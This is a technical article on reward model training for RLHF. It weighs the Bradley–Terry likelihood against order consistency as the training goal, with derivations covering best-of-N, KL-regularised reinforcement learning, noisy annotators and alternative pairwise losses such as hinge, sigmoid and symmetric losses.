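# Order consistency versus Bradley–Terry likelihood as the goal of reward model training

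## How reward models are trained on comparisons and what they are used for

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that assigns a score to a response y to a prompt x. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores in place of human judgments to guide a language model on prompts where no one has compared responses. The usual training method maximises the likelihood of the human choices under the Bradley–Terry (BT) model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argued that this is one of several sufficient methods, because the scores only have to put responses in the right order.

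### Preference data

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer takes a language model that has learned to predict text, fine-tunes it on good answers written by people, and samples responses from it. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The training record holds the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not how much better the chosen answer was.

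Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or politeness, where no single answer is correct. But these choices are judgments and can be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may prefer a false answer because it sounds confident, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree about the same pair.

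The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose final output layer is replaced by a small new one. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer combines them into one score.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The BT model links scores to choices through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

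$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

If two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the model predicts that annotators choose the higher-scoring response with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5.

To train the reward model, a developer adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the BT loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice, averaged over the dataset. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single comparison is

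$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the response with score 2.0 and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. A gradient step shifts the score gap in favour of the chosen response, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 choose the first response. If the model gives the first response a probability of 0.73, the 73 steps in its favour have size 0.27 each and the 27 steps against it have size 0.73 each, so they cancel. A model that is free to set this gap therefore learns to predict the observed share.

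### Noisy evaluations behind the formula

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first wrote the formula in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than a dozen ways to derive it. The derivation that fits annotation best assumes that people compare noisy evaluations.

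Let each response have a fixed true reward $r_i$. An annotator perceives $u_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is an error, and picks the response with the larger perceived value. Sun and colleagues attach the error to the person: each annotator has a bias for or against each response and decides deterministically given those biases, so the randomness comes from which annotator happens to label the pair. Now let the errors be independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $w_i = e^{r_i}$. The perceived value $u_2$ then falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-w_2 e^{-t})$, and $u_1$ has density $w_1 e^{-t}\exp(-w_1 e^{-t})$. Multiplying the two and integrating over all $t$, with the substitution $s = e^{-t}$, gives the probability that response 1 wins:

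$$P(u_1 > u_2) = \int_0^\infty w_1\, e^{-(w_1+w_2)s}\, ds = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Other error distributions lead to other formulas. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed Gaussian errors. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the choice probability is $\Phi(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. A gap of 1.0 then gives 0.84, compared with 0.73 under the BT model. The results differ mostly because the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8 in the BT model and 1 in this version of Thurstone's. If both had the BT model's standard deviation, Thurstone's formula would give 0.71. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually look very similar once fitted to data.

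Each choice of noise has a rationale. If a perception is the average of many small stimuli, its errors are roughly Gaussian; if it is the largest of them, its errors often follow a Gumbel distribution. It seems doubtful that anyone could tell which rationale holds for people comparing chatbot answers, and Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the BT form to empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

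The derivation shows that a score gap under the BT model measures how far apart two responses are in units of annotator noise. If the errors have a spread of $b$ instead of 1, the choice probability becomes $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/b)$. A small difference in quality judged carefully can produce the same choices as a large one judged carelessly, so the fitted score gap reflects $(r_1-r_2)/b$ and choices alone cannot separate the two parts. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that multiply the gap by a separate reliability factor for each annotator.

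Adding a constant to all scores does not change the predicted probabilities, because the constant cancels in the difference. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 also give 0.73. The constant can differ between prompts, as long as all responses to the same prompt share it. Doubling every score squares the odds of every choice, so 0.73 becomes 0.88 and 0.90 becomes 0.99, and only pairs with equal scores stay at 0.5. Neither change affects the order of responses to a prompt.

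### Rating chatbots and scoring responses

The BT model was made for tournaments, and the closest thing to a tournament in this field is Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by votes. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before seeing their names. The site fits one BT score per model, with one score fixed at zero. In January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. Sun and colleagues use a later count of 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 matches per model. The site is now called Arena, and on 22 November 2026 it showed 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). It still uses a BT fit, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists extra terms that correct for voting habits such as favouring the model on the left.

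Reward modelling uses the same formula, but the "players" are individual responses. A typical dataset compares each response only once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the maximum-likelihood score of an item that wins all its comparisons is infinite, and a response with one comparison has either won all of them or lost all of them. No chain of comparisons connects one pair to another either. A table of fitted scores would also be useless for a reward model's purpose, which is to score responses that did not exist when the comparisons were collected.

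Sports statisticians faced a similar problem when they had to rate teams early in a season, with few results. Since the 1970s, they have addressed it by predicting a team's strength from its features. A reward model likewise predicts a score from features of the text. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, and the BT loss reduces to logistic regression on the feature differences $\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$. All comparisons share the weights $\eta$, so a choice between two answers about South African politics also shifts the scores of answers about cooking, to the extent that they have features in common.

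Sun and colleagues prove that when a neural network replaces the weighted sum, the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the features and that training gets close to the best fit the network allows. The guarantee applies to probabilities learned across many different pairs. The usual dataset doesn't have 100 votes on a single pair, so the reward model has to infer a figure such as 73 out of 100 from single votes on similar pairs.

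### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Once trained, a reward model has two main uses. The simpler is best-of-N, which samples N responses to each prompt from the language model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. The language model's parameters do not change. The output depends only on which response scores highest, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores, such as cubing them, would not change it.

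The other use is to train the language model itself. Here π(y | x) stands for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL-regularised reinforcement learning raises the expected reward while charging a price for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

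The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The weight β sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build a method that skips the separate reward model on the fact that this problem has an exact solution:

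$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Actual training, usually with the proximal policy optimization algorithm, only approximates this solution.

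The optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the optimum favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, as in the BT model.

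Best-of-N does not depend on the gaps in this way. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a common formula for how far the procedure moves the output from the reference model, log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. The formula depends only on N and not on the rewards, though the true divergence can be well below that value when there are few possible responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a procedure that lies between the two uses. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. For a fixed λ, its output approaches the exact KL-regularised optimum (with λ in the role of β) as n grows. As λ shrinks to zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-N.

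### Order, scale and calibrated probability

When a reward model scores two responses, the order is which response scores higher, and the scale is how much higher it scores. Order consistency means that the order agrees with a stated reference, which can be the true reward, which nobody observes, or the annotators' choices, which contain mistakes. A predicted choice probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency. For example, among all pairs where the reward model predicts a 0.73 probability that annotators will choose the first response, they choose it in 73%.

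A reward model can be well calibrated or order responses correctly without doing both. If it doubles all the correct scores, the order stays perfect but the probabilities become overconfident. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts 0.5 for every pair. Those predictions are perfectly calibrated if the pairs come in random order, but the scores don't rank the responses. Only probabilities that are right for each individual pair determine both the order of the responses and the gaps between their scores.

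Descriptions of the BT loss differ on its goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents the objective as only ranking pairs correctly, while *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same loss as moving the predicted win probabilities until they match the human win rates. The loss values support the second description, since a correctly ordered pair still has a loss of 0.31 at a gap of 1.0 and 0.13 at a gap of 2.0, so training continues to change the gap after the order is right. Whether this further training is useful depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N uses only their order, while the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning depends on every gap. This leaves open whether training should aim for the correct order alone, the correct scale as well, or calibrated probabilities.

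## The argument that a correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues support their claim that a correct order is enough by comparing reward modelling with ordinary classification. Neural network classifiers tend to be overconfident, yet people rely on them because they usually name the right class. By the same reasoning, a reward model can be useful even if its predicted choice probabilities are wrong. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the version presented as a talk at the ICLR conference, repeats the argument.

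### From matching signs to an increasing function

Let $r(x,y)$ be the true reward of response y to prompt x, and $\hat r(x,y)$ the score that the reward model assigns. Sun and colleagues require that for any two distinct prompt-response pairs

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

The product is positive only if both differences have the same sign, so the reward model must always give the better response the higher score. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 4. Scores of 0, 10 and 11 meet this condition, even though the second gap is twice the first in true reward but only a tenth of the first in the scores.

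The condition implies that $\hat r = h(r)$ for some strictly increasing function h. In this example, the scores give h(1) = 0, h(2) = 10 and h(4) = 11. The strict inequality rules out ties in true reward, so each value of r has only one score. The function is increasing because a higher true reward always comes with a higher score. If ties were possible, h would exist only if tied responses had equal scores.

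Sun and colleagues then claim that replacing r with h(r) may change the predicted choice probabilities but "won't affect optimization results". They have in mind sampling-based methods such as best-of-N, and contextual bandits, where a learner sees a situation and picks one action. In both, the goal is to find the best option, and an increasing function does not change which option that is.

### Proof for best-of-N

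Suppose a language model writes N responses to a prompt x, and let $y^*$ be the one with the highest true reward, so that $r(x,y^*) > r(x,y_i)$ for every other response $y_i$. Since h is strictly increasing, $h(r(x,y^*)) > h(r(x,y_i))$. So $y^*$ also has the highest score, and best-of-N returns it. Best-of-N therefore returns the same response from every batch as it would using the true reward, and a reward model with perfectly calibrated probabilities could not improve on that.

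The proof compares only responses to the same prompt, so h can be a different increasing function for each prompt. Suppose two answers to a cooking question have true rewards of 1 and 2, and two answers to a history question have true rewards of 5 and 6. If a reward model scores the cooking answers 10 and 20 and the history answers 0.1 and 0.2, best-of-N still picks the better answer to each question, but the model gets all four comparisons between a cooking answer and a history answer wrong.

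Sun and colleagues' condition covers pairs of answers to different prompts as well as pairs to the same prompt, so it excludes this reward model. Including both makes sense for their paper, which also studies annotators who compare answers to different prompts. But the condition is stricter than best-of-N requires. It is also hard to meet with the usual data, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores.

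*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) extends the result from selecting responses to training the language model. Its method trains the model to imitate the output of best-of-N, so that it no longer has to sample N responses. The training objective depends on a response's reward only through the probability that a random response from the reference model scores lower. Any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves that probability, and therefore the objective, unchanged.

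All this assumes a perfect order, and real reward models make mistakes. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that shows which mistakes matter. Let u be the quantile of a response's score among all the responses the language model might give to the prompt, so that u = 0.99 means it scores higher than 99% of them. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at that quantile. The best of N independent responses lies below u only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$. The winner's quantile therefore has density $N u^{N-1}$, and its expected true reward is

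$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The scores matter only through u, the rank within the prompt. As N grows, the density concentrates near u = 1, so mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about 47% of the time.

In an extreme case, a reward model ranks 100 equally likely responses, with true rewards from 1 to 100, correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 98% of pairs correctly, but best-of-64 returns the worst response 47% of the time and best-of-256 returns it 92% of the time. Gui and colleagues produced less extreme failures in simulation. In one setting where a larger N eventually lowered the true reward, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.828. In their tests on real pools of candidate responses, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation.

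### Annotators who make mistakes

Nobody observes the true reward, so a developer can only check a reward model's order against annotators' choices. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators find it harder to tell two responses apart when their true rewards are close, an idea they take from psychology. Let a = +1 if the annotator chooses the first response and a = −1 if the annotator chooses the second, and let $\Delta r = |r_1 - r_2|$ be the gap in true reward. The probability of a correct choice is then

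$$P\big(a\,(r_1 - r_2) > 0 \mid \Delta r\big) = \xi(\Delta r)$$

where ξ is an increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. The BT model is the special case ξ(Δr) = σ(Δr), and Thurstone's model is ξ(Δr) = Φ(Δr). For their simulations, Sun and colleagues use σ(kΔr), where k stands for the annotator's skill. At k = 0 the annotator guesses, and as k grows the mistakes disappear. With a gap of 1, an annotator with k = 1 is right 73% of the time and one with k = 3 is right 95% of the time.

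This model also explains why Sun and colleagues are interested in comparisons across prompts. Two answers to the same prompt, sampled from the same language model, are often about equally good. Answers to different prompts are further apart on average, so annotators should make fewer mistakes when comparing them. They prove this for symmetric, single-peaked reward distributions when ξ is concave. The proof assumes that a person can compare a cooking answer with a history answer as reliably as two cooking answers that differ equally in quality, which seems doubtful.

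Their training goal is the share of annotations that the reward model agrees with. If $\hat H$ is the sign of $\hat r_1 - \hat r_2$, this share is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\big[a = \hat H\big]$$

Sun and colleagues call this quantity a loss, although a developer would want to maximise it. It measures order consistency with the annotations, and minimising the BT loss is one way to raise it. They note that the BT loss is also meant to produce calibrated probabilities, which may be a harder problem. But best-of-N sampling depends on order consistency with the true reward, and high agreement with fallible annotators doesn't obviously ensure it.

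### The proposition and its premise

Sun and colleagues connect the two with a proposition. Suppose the reward model agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of annotations, where δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. Then, leaving aside gaps that account for at most a share δ of comparisons, the reward model agrees with the true order at a given gap with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\xi^2 + \varepsilon\,(1-\xi)^2$$

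If ξ is also at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+1-3\varepsilon}+\varepsilon$ for all but a fraction κ of comparisons, the reward model correctly orders at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of all pairs.

The proof starts by averaging over gaps. If the reward model disagrees with annotators on at most δε of all comparisons, then the gaps at which it disagrees more than a share ε of the time account for at most δ of all comparisons. A shorter argument than the paper's then gives a better bound. At any remaining gap, the reward model can be wrong about the true order only if the annotator was wrong, which has probability 1 − ξ, or if the reward model disagreed with the annotator, which has probability at most ε. It is therefore right with probability at least ξ − ε. This exceeds the published bound by (1 − ξ)(ξ − 2ε), so the published bound is correct but loose.

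The premise is the weak point because it requires the reward model to agree with more than 85% of annotations, since δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. These must be fresh annotations, because a large network can memorise its training labels. If annotators make their mistakes at random, no reward model can agree with them more often than they are right on average. A reward model with the true order agrees with an annotator exactly when the annotator is right, and reversing the order of a pair cannot raise the agreement, because annotators are right at least half the time.

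An example in the same paper shows how low this ceiling can be. Sun and colleagues let the true rewards of responses to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, and set annotators' accuracy to σ(kΔr). They report that annotators are right 67.5% of the time when $k^2s^2$ is 1, and 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3% of the time when it is 2, 4 and 10, respectively. In all four cases, no reward model can reach 85% agreement with the annotators, so the proposition does not apply to any reward model.

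These figures appear slightly too low, because they match a variance of $s^2$, while the difference between two independent rewards has variance $2s^2$. Integrating with $2s^2$ gives 72.5%, 77.8%, about 83% and about 88%. Only the last is above the threshold, and it requires annotators far more consistent than those in the first case.

Agreement above 85% is also not enough for a useful guarantee. If agreement is 1 − η, then δε = η, and the minimum of 4ε + δ is $4\sqrt{\eta}$. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, between 5% and 38% of labels are wrong, so agreement can reach at most 95%. With η = 0.05 and κ = 0, the proposition guarantees only that the reward model orders at least about 11% of pairs correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. The guarantee exceeds 50% only when agreement is above 98.4%. The conference version keeps the same premise.

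A reward model can agree closely with inaccurate annotators if their mistakes are predictable. Suppose annotators always choose the more confident answer, and this answer is the better one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that has learned to detect confidence could agree with nearly every annotation, but it would also repeat the annotators' mistakes on the other 20%.

### Agreement measured against its ceiling

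The argument works if one measures agreement against the highest attainable level instead of against 100%. Assume that all annotators share one true reward, and that on every pair with different true rewards an annotator picks the better response with some probability ξ above one half. If the reward model orders a pair correctly, it agrees with the annotator with probability ξ. If it orders the pair wrongly, it agrees with probability 1 − ξ. The mistake costs 2ξ − 1, and averaging over all pairs gives

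$$\mathbb{E}[\xi] - \text{agreement} = \mathbb{E}\big[(2\xi-1)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{wrongly ordered}\}\big]$$

The right-hand side is never negative. It is zero only if the reward model orders every pair correctly, apart from pairs that are never compared. The true order therefore gives the highest possible agreement, and any reward model that reaches this level has the true order, whether the level is 95% or 67.5%.

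Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, derive this result for ranking problems such as document retrieval and credit scoring. They show that the ranking rule with the fewest expected errors follows the more likely label on every pair. For labels with Gaussian noise, they show that a rule's excess error over the best possible rule is the expected value of |2Φ(Δ) − 1| over wrongly ordered pairs, where Δ is the true gap divided by the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. This is the identity above with ξ = Φ(|Δ|). They also note that any strictly increasing transformation of an optimal scoring function is optimal, so Sun and colleagues' point about order-preserving transformations still holds when labels are noisy.

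This version requires weaker assumptions about annotators than Sun and colleagues make. Accuracy doesn't have to rise with the gap between two answers, and it can be lower for long or technical answers, as long as annotators are right more often than not on every pair. This condition excludes the annotators who always prefer the more confident answer, since they are always wrong on some pairs. Annotators who want different things are also excluded, because there may then be no single true order to recover.

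The identity gives more weight to mistakes on pairs with larger true gaps. With BT annotators, wrongly ordering a pair lowers the expected agreement on that pair by 5 percentage points if the true gap is 0.1, 46 points if it is 1, and 91 points if it is 3. So although the objective only counts signs, correcting a mistake on a pair with a large gap improves it much more than correctly ordering two responses of nearly equal quality. This matters when a reward model is too simple to represent the full order and has to get some pairs wrong.

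The same weights can be used to work out what a given level of agreement implies. Suppose the ceiling is 72.5% and a reward model agrees with 70.5% of fresh annotations. The shortfall of 0.02 is an average over all comparisons, and each wrongly ordered pair with a gap of at least 1 has a weight of at least 0.46. Such pairs therefore make up at most 0.02/0.46, or about 4%, of all comparisons. Sun and colleagues' proposition gives no guarantee for this reward model.

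To use this bound, a developer has to know the ceiling, which is the annotators' average accuracy. Two annotators per pair are enough for a rough estimate. If their errors are independent, they agree with each other with probability $(1+(2\xi-1)^2)/2$. If they agree on 73% of pairs, then $(2\xi-1)^2$ averages 0.46, which puts the average of $2\xi-1$ between 0.46 and 0.68 and the ceiling between 73% and 84%. This range is wide, but it includes 75%, so 75% agreement with the annotators is not by itself evidence of a bad reward model.

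A developer has a finite sample of annotations and can only find the order that agrees best with them. Clémençon and colleagues bound the resulting loss in accuracy, compared with the best ranking rule in the same class, by a quantity proportional to $\sqrt{V/n}$, where n is the number of labelled items and V measures how flexible the class is. The bound also holds when each item appears in only one comparison, as most responses in preference data do. Their faster rates, close to 1/n, depend on comparing every item with every other. For reward models with billions of parameters, V is probably too large for either bound to be informative.

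The other complication is that agreement is a step function of the scores. A small change in the reward model's parameters usually doesn't change the sign of any score difference, so the gradient is usually zero and gradient descent can't optimise agreement directly. Developers therefore minimise a smooth loss, such as the BT loss, that leads to the same order.

### Improvement under KL-regularised reinforcement learning

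The best-of-N proof does not apply to KL-regularised reinforcement learning, where the optimal policy depends on the size of every gap between scores. Sun and colleagues evaluated their reward models with best-of-N, partly because training a language model for each of their 12,000 setups would have taken too much compute. Their experiments therefore do not test whether a correct order is enough for reinforcement learning.

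A weaker result does hold. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward model with the correct order leads to a better policy than the reference model. They assume that there are finitely many responses, that the reference model gives each of them a positive probability, and that at least two differ in true reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for the scores $\hat r$ and any penalty weight β above zero. If $\hat r$ ranks one response above another whenever the true reward does, then

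$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$$

Responses with equal true rewards can have any scores relative to each other. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, so, as with best-of-N, the order of responses to different prompts does not matter.

Nishimori and colleagues prove the theorem by grouping responses with equal true rewards and showing that every group that gains probability is better than every group that loses it. They also give a shorter argument for direct preference optimization, the method that skips the separate reward model, and it works here too. Define the weight

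$$w(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The average of w under the reference model is 1, because the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The change in expected true reward is therefore a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[wr]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(w,r)$$

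To find its sign, draw two responses y and y′ independently from the reference model. The covariance equals

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w(y)-w(y'))(r(y)-r(y'))\big]$$

The weight w increases with the score, and the score has the same order as the true reward, so the difference in weight between two responses never has the opposite sign to the difference in true reward. The product of these differences is positive whenever the true rewards differ. By assumption, at least two responses with different true rewards have positive probability, so the covariance is positive.

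Like the corrected argument above, Nishimori and colleagues assume that annotators are more likely to choose the better response in each pair. Under this assumption, a reward model with the highest attainable agreement has the true order, and training on its scores improves the language model. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), still describes a correct order as sufficient for policy improvement.

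The theorem guarantees an improvement in expected reward over the reference model, but not the best balance between reward and penalty. In an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, a reference model that gives each a probability of one third has an expected reward of 1 and no penalty. With β = 1, its objective value is 1. Training on the true reward raises the expected reward to 1.58 with a penalty of 0.27, for an objective value of 1.31. Multiplying all the scores by ten keeps the order the same, but the optimal policy for those scores puts almost all its probability on the best response. The expected true reward rises to 2.0 and the penalty to 1.10, so the objective value, measured with the true reward, is 0.90. The expected reward is higher than the reference model's, as the theorem guarantees, but the objective value is lower than if the model had been left unchanged.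 If the scores are too close together, the policy stays too close to the reference model and the improvement can be very small.

The theorem also requires the order to be right on every pair. In the earlier example of 100 responses with true rewards from 1 to 100, the reward model misplaces only the worst response. Suppose its scores run from 1 to 100, with the worst response at 100. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the optimal policy gives that response a probability of 63%. The expected true reward falls from 50.5 under the reference model to about 37, although the reward model orders 98% of pairs correctly.

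## Pairwise losses and margins that can replace the Bradley–Terry loss

Agreement with annotators changes in jumps, so even a developer who only wants the right order needs to minimise a smooth loss instead. The BT loss is one candidate, and others come from treating reward modelling as binary classification. The input is a pair of responses, the label a is +1 if the annotator chose the first and −1 otherwise, and the reward model predicts the label from the sign of the score gap $z = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. A pairwise loss is then a function ℓ(az), where az is the gap in favour of the chosen response. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, take their candidates for ℓ from decades of work on classifiers. They argue that subtracting two scores follows from giving each response a single number to maximise, and doesn't require the BT model.

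### Seven losses and the gaps that minimise them

Nishimori and colleagues compare seven losses by the properties in the table below, where u stands for az. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) equals a constant K for every u. The last column gives the gap that minimises the expected loss on a single pair when annotators choose the first response with probability p = 0.7.

| Loss | ℓ(u) | Convex | Symmetric | Choice probability recoverable | Best gap at p = 0.7 |
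|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (BT) | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | Yes | No | Yes | 0.85 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-u)$ | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Squared | $(u-1)^2$ | Yes | No | Yes | 0.4 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | Yes | No | Yes | 0.42 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{u})$ | No | Yes | No | unbounded |
| Ramp | $(1-u)/2$, clipped to between 0 and 1 | No | Yes | No | any gap of 1 or more |
| Unhinged | $1-u$ | Yes | Yes | No | unbounded |

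The expected loss on the pair is

$$C_p(z) = p\,\ell(z) + (1-p)\,\ell(-z)$$

For the logistic loss, the derivative of $C_p$ is σ(z) − p, so the minimum is at z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 when p = 0.7. For the same p, the squared loss has its minimum at 2p − 1 = 0.4, and the exponential loss at half the logistic value. All three gaps change with p, so a developer can convert them back into a probability. The hinge loss has its minimum at a gap of 1 whether p is 0.7 or 0.99, so p cannot be recovered from the gap. The expected sigmoid loss is p − (2p − 1)σ(z), which keeps falling as the gap grows.

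The sigmoid loss equals 1 − σ(u), the probability that the BT model gives to the choice the annotator did not make. Minimising it maximises the average probability of the observed choices, while minimising the BT loss maximises their average log probability. The BT loss therefore penalises confident mistakes more heavily. At u = −5 it is 5.01, while the sigmoid loss is 0.99. If all scores grow very large, the average sigmoid loss approaches the share of annotations that the reward model gets wrong. The sigmoid loss is therefore probably the smooth loss in the table closest to the order-consistency objective of Sun and colleagues.

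A nonconvex loss can also recover probabilities. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss, (1 − σ(u))², which never exceeds 1 but has its minimum at the same 0.85 as the BT loss. They include it in a family they describe as convex, although the Savage loss is not convex.

All these losses score the preferred response higher, but they produce rewards on different scales. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under KL-regularised reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 55 when the reward gap is 0.4 and by about 4,800 when it is 0.85. A developer who changes the loss therefore has to choose β again.

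### Why the sign comes out right

A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every p other than 0.5, driving the expected loss on a pair to its lowest value forces z to have the sign of the more likely label. For convex losses there is a simple test: the slope ℓ′(0) has to be negative. At z = 0 the slope of the expected loss is

$$C_p'(0) = p\,\ell'(0) - (1-p)\,\ell'(0) = (2p-1)\,\ell'(0)$$

If $p > 0.5$, this slope is negative, so a small positive gap has a lower expected loss than a zero gap. Because $C_p$ is convex, no negative gap has a lower expected loss than a zero gap, so the minimum lies at a positive gap. The sigmoid and ramp losses are not convex, but their expected losses also fall as $z$ rises through zero when $p > 0.5$. All seven losses in the table are calibrated.

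The condition excludes some natural choices, such as the perceptron loss, max(0, −u), which is zero for correctly ordered pairs and grows with the size of the mistake on the others. Its expected value is lowest at z = 0 for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so a reward model that gives all responses the same score minimises it. To get the order right, a loss must still decrease when the preferred response's score rises from a tie.

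Nishimori and colleagues use calibration to prove that the minimiser of any such loss has the same order as the true reward. The proof assumes that annotators are usually right and that every pair can appear in the data. Extending the result from one pair to all pairs also requires a single score that reaches the best gap on every pair at once. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a score may not exist even when preferences are consistently ordered.

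Real training stops short of the exact minimum. For the BT loss, Wills and colleagues give a standard bound on the damage. Let the excess loss be the amount by which the average BT loss exceeds the lowest value that any predictor of pairwise choices could reach. Then

$$\text{highest attainable agreement} - \text{agreement} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$$

An excess BT loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall in agreement of up to 14 percentage points, and limiting the shortfall to 2 points requires an excess loss of 0.0002. A small shortfall does not similarly limit the excess loss, because doubling a set of correct scores raises the BT loss but leaves agreement unchanged.

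### Symmetric losses and flipped labels

Suppose random errors flip each label with probability ε, below one half and the same for all pairs. Let R be the average loss of a reward model on the original labels. If the loss is symmetric, its average on the flipped labels is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon\,(K - R) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon K$$

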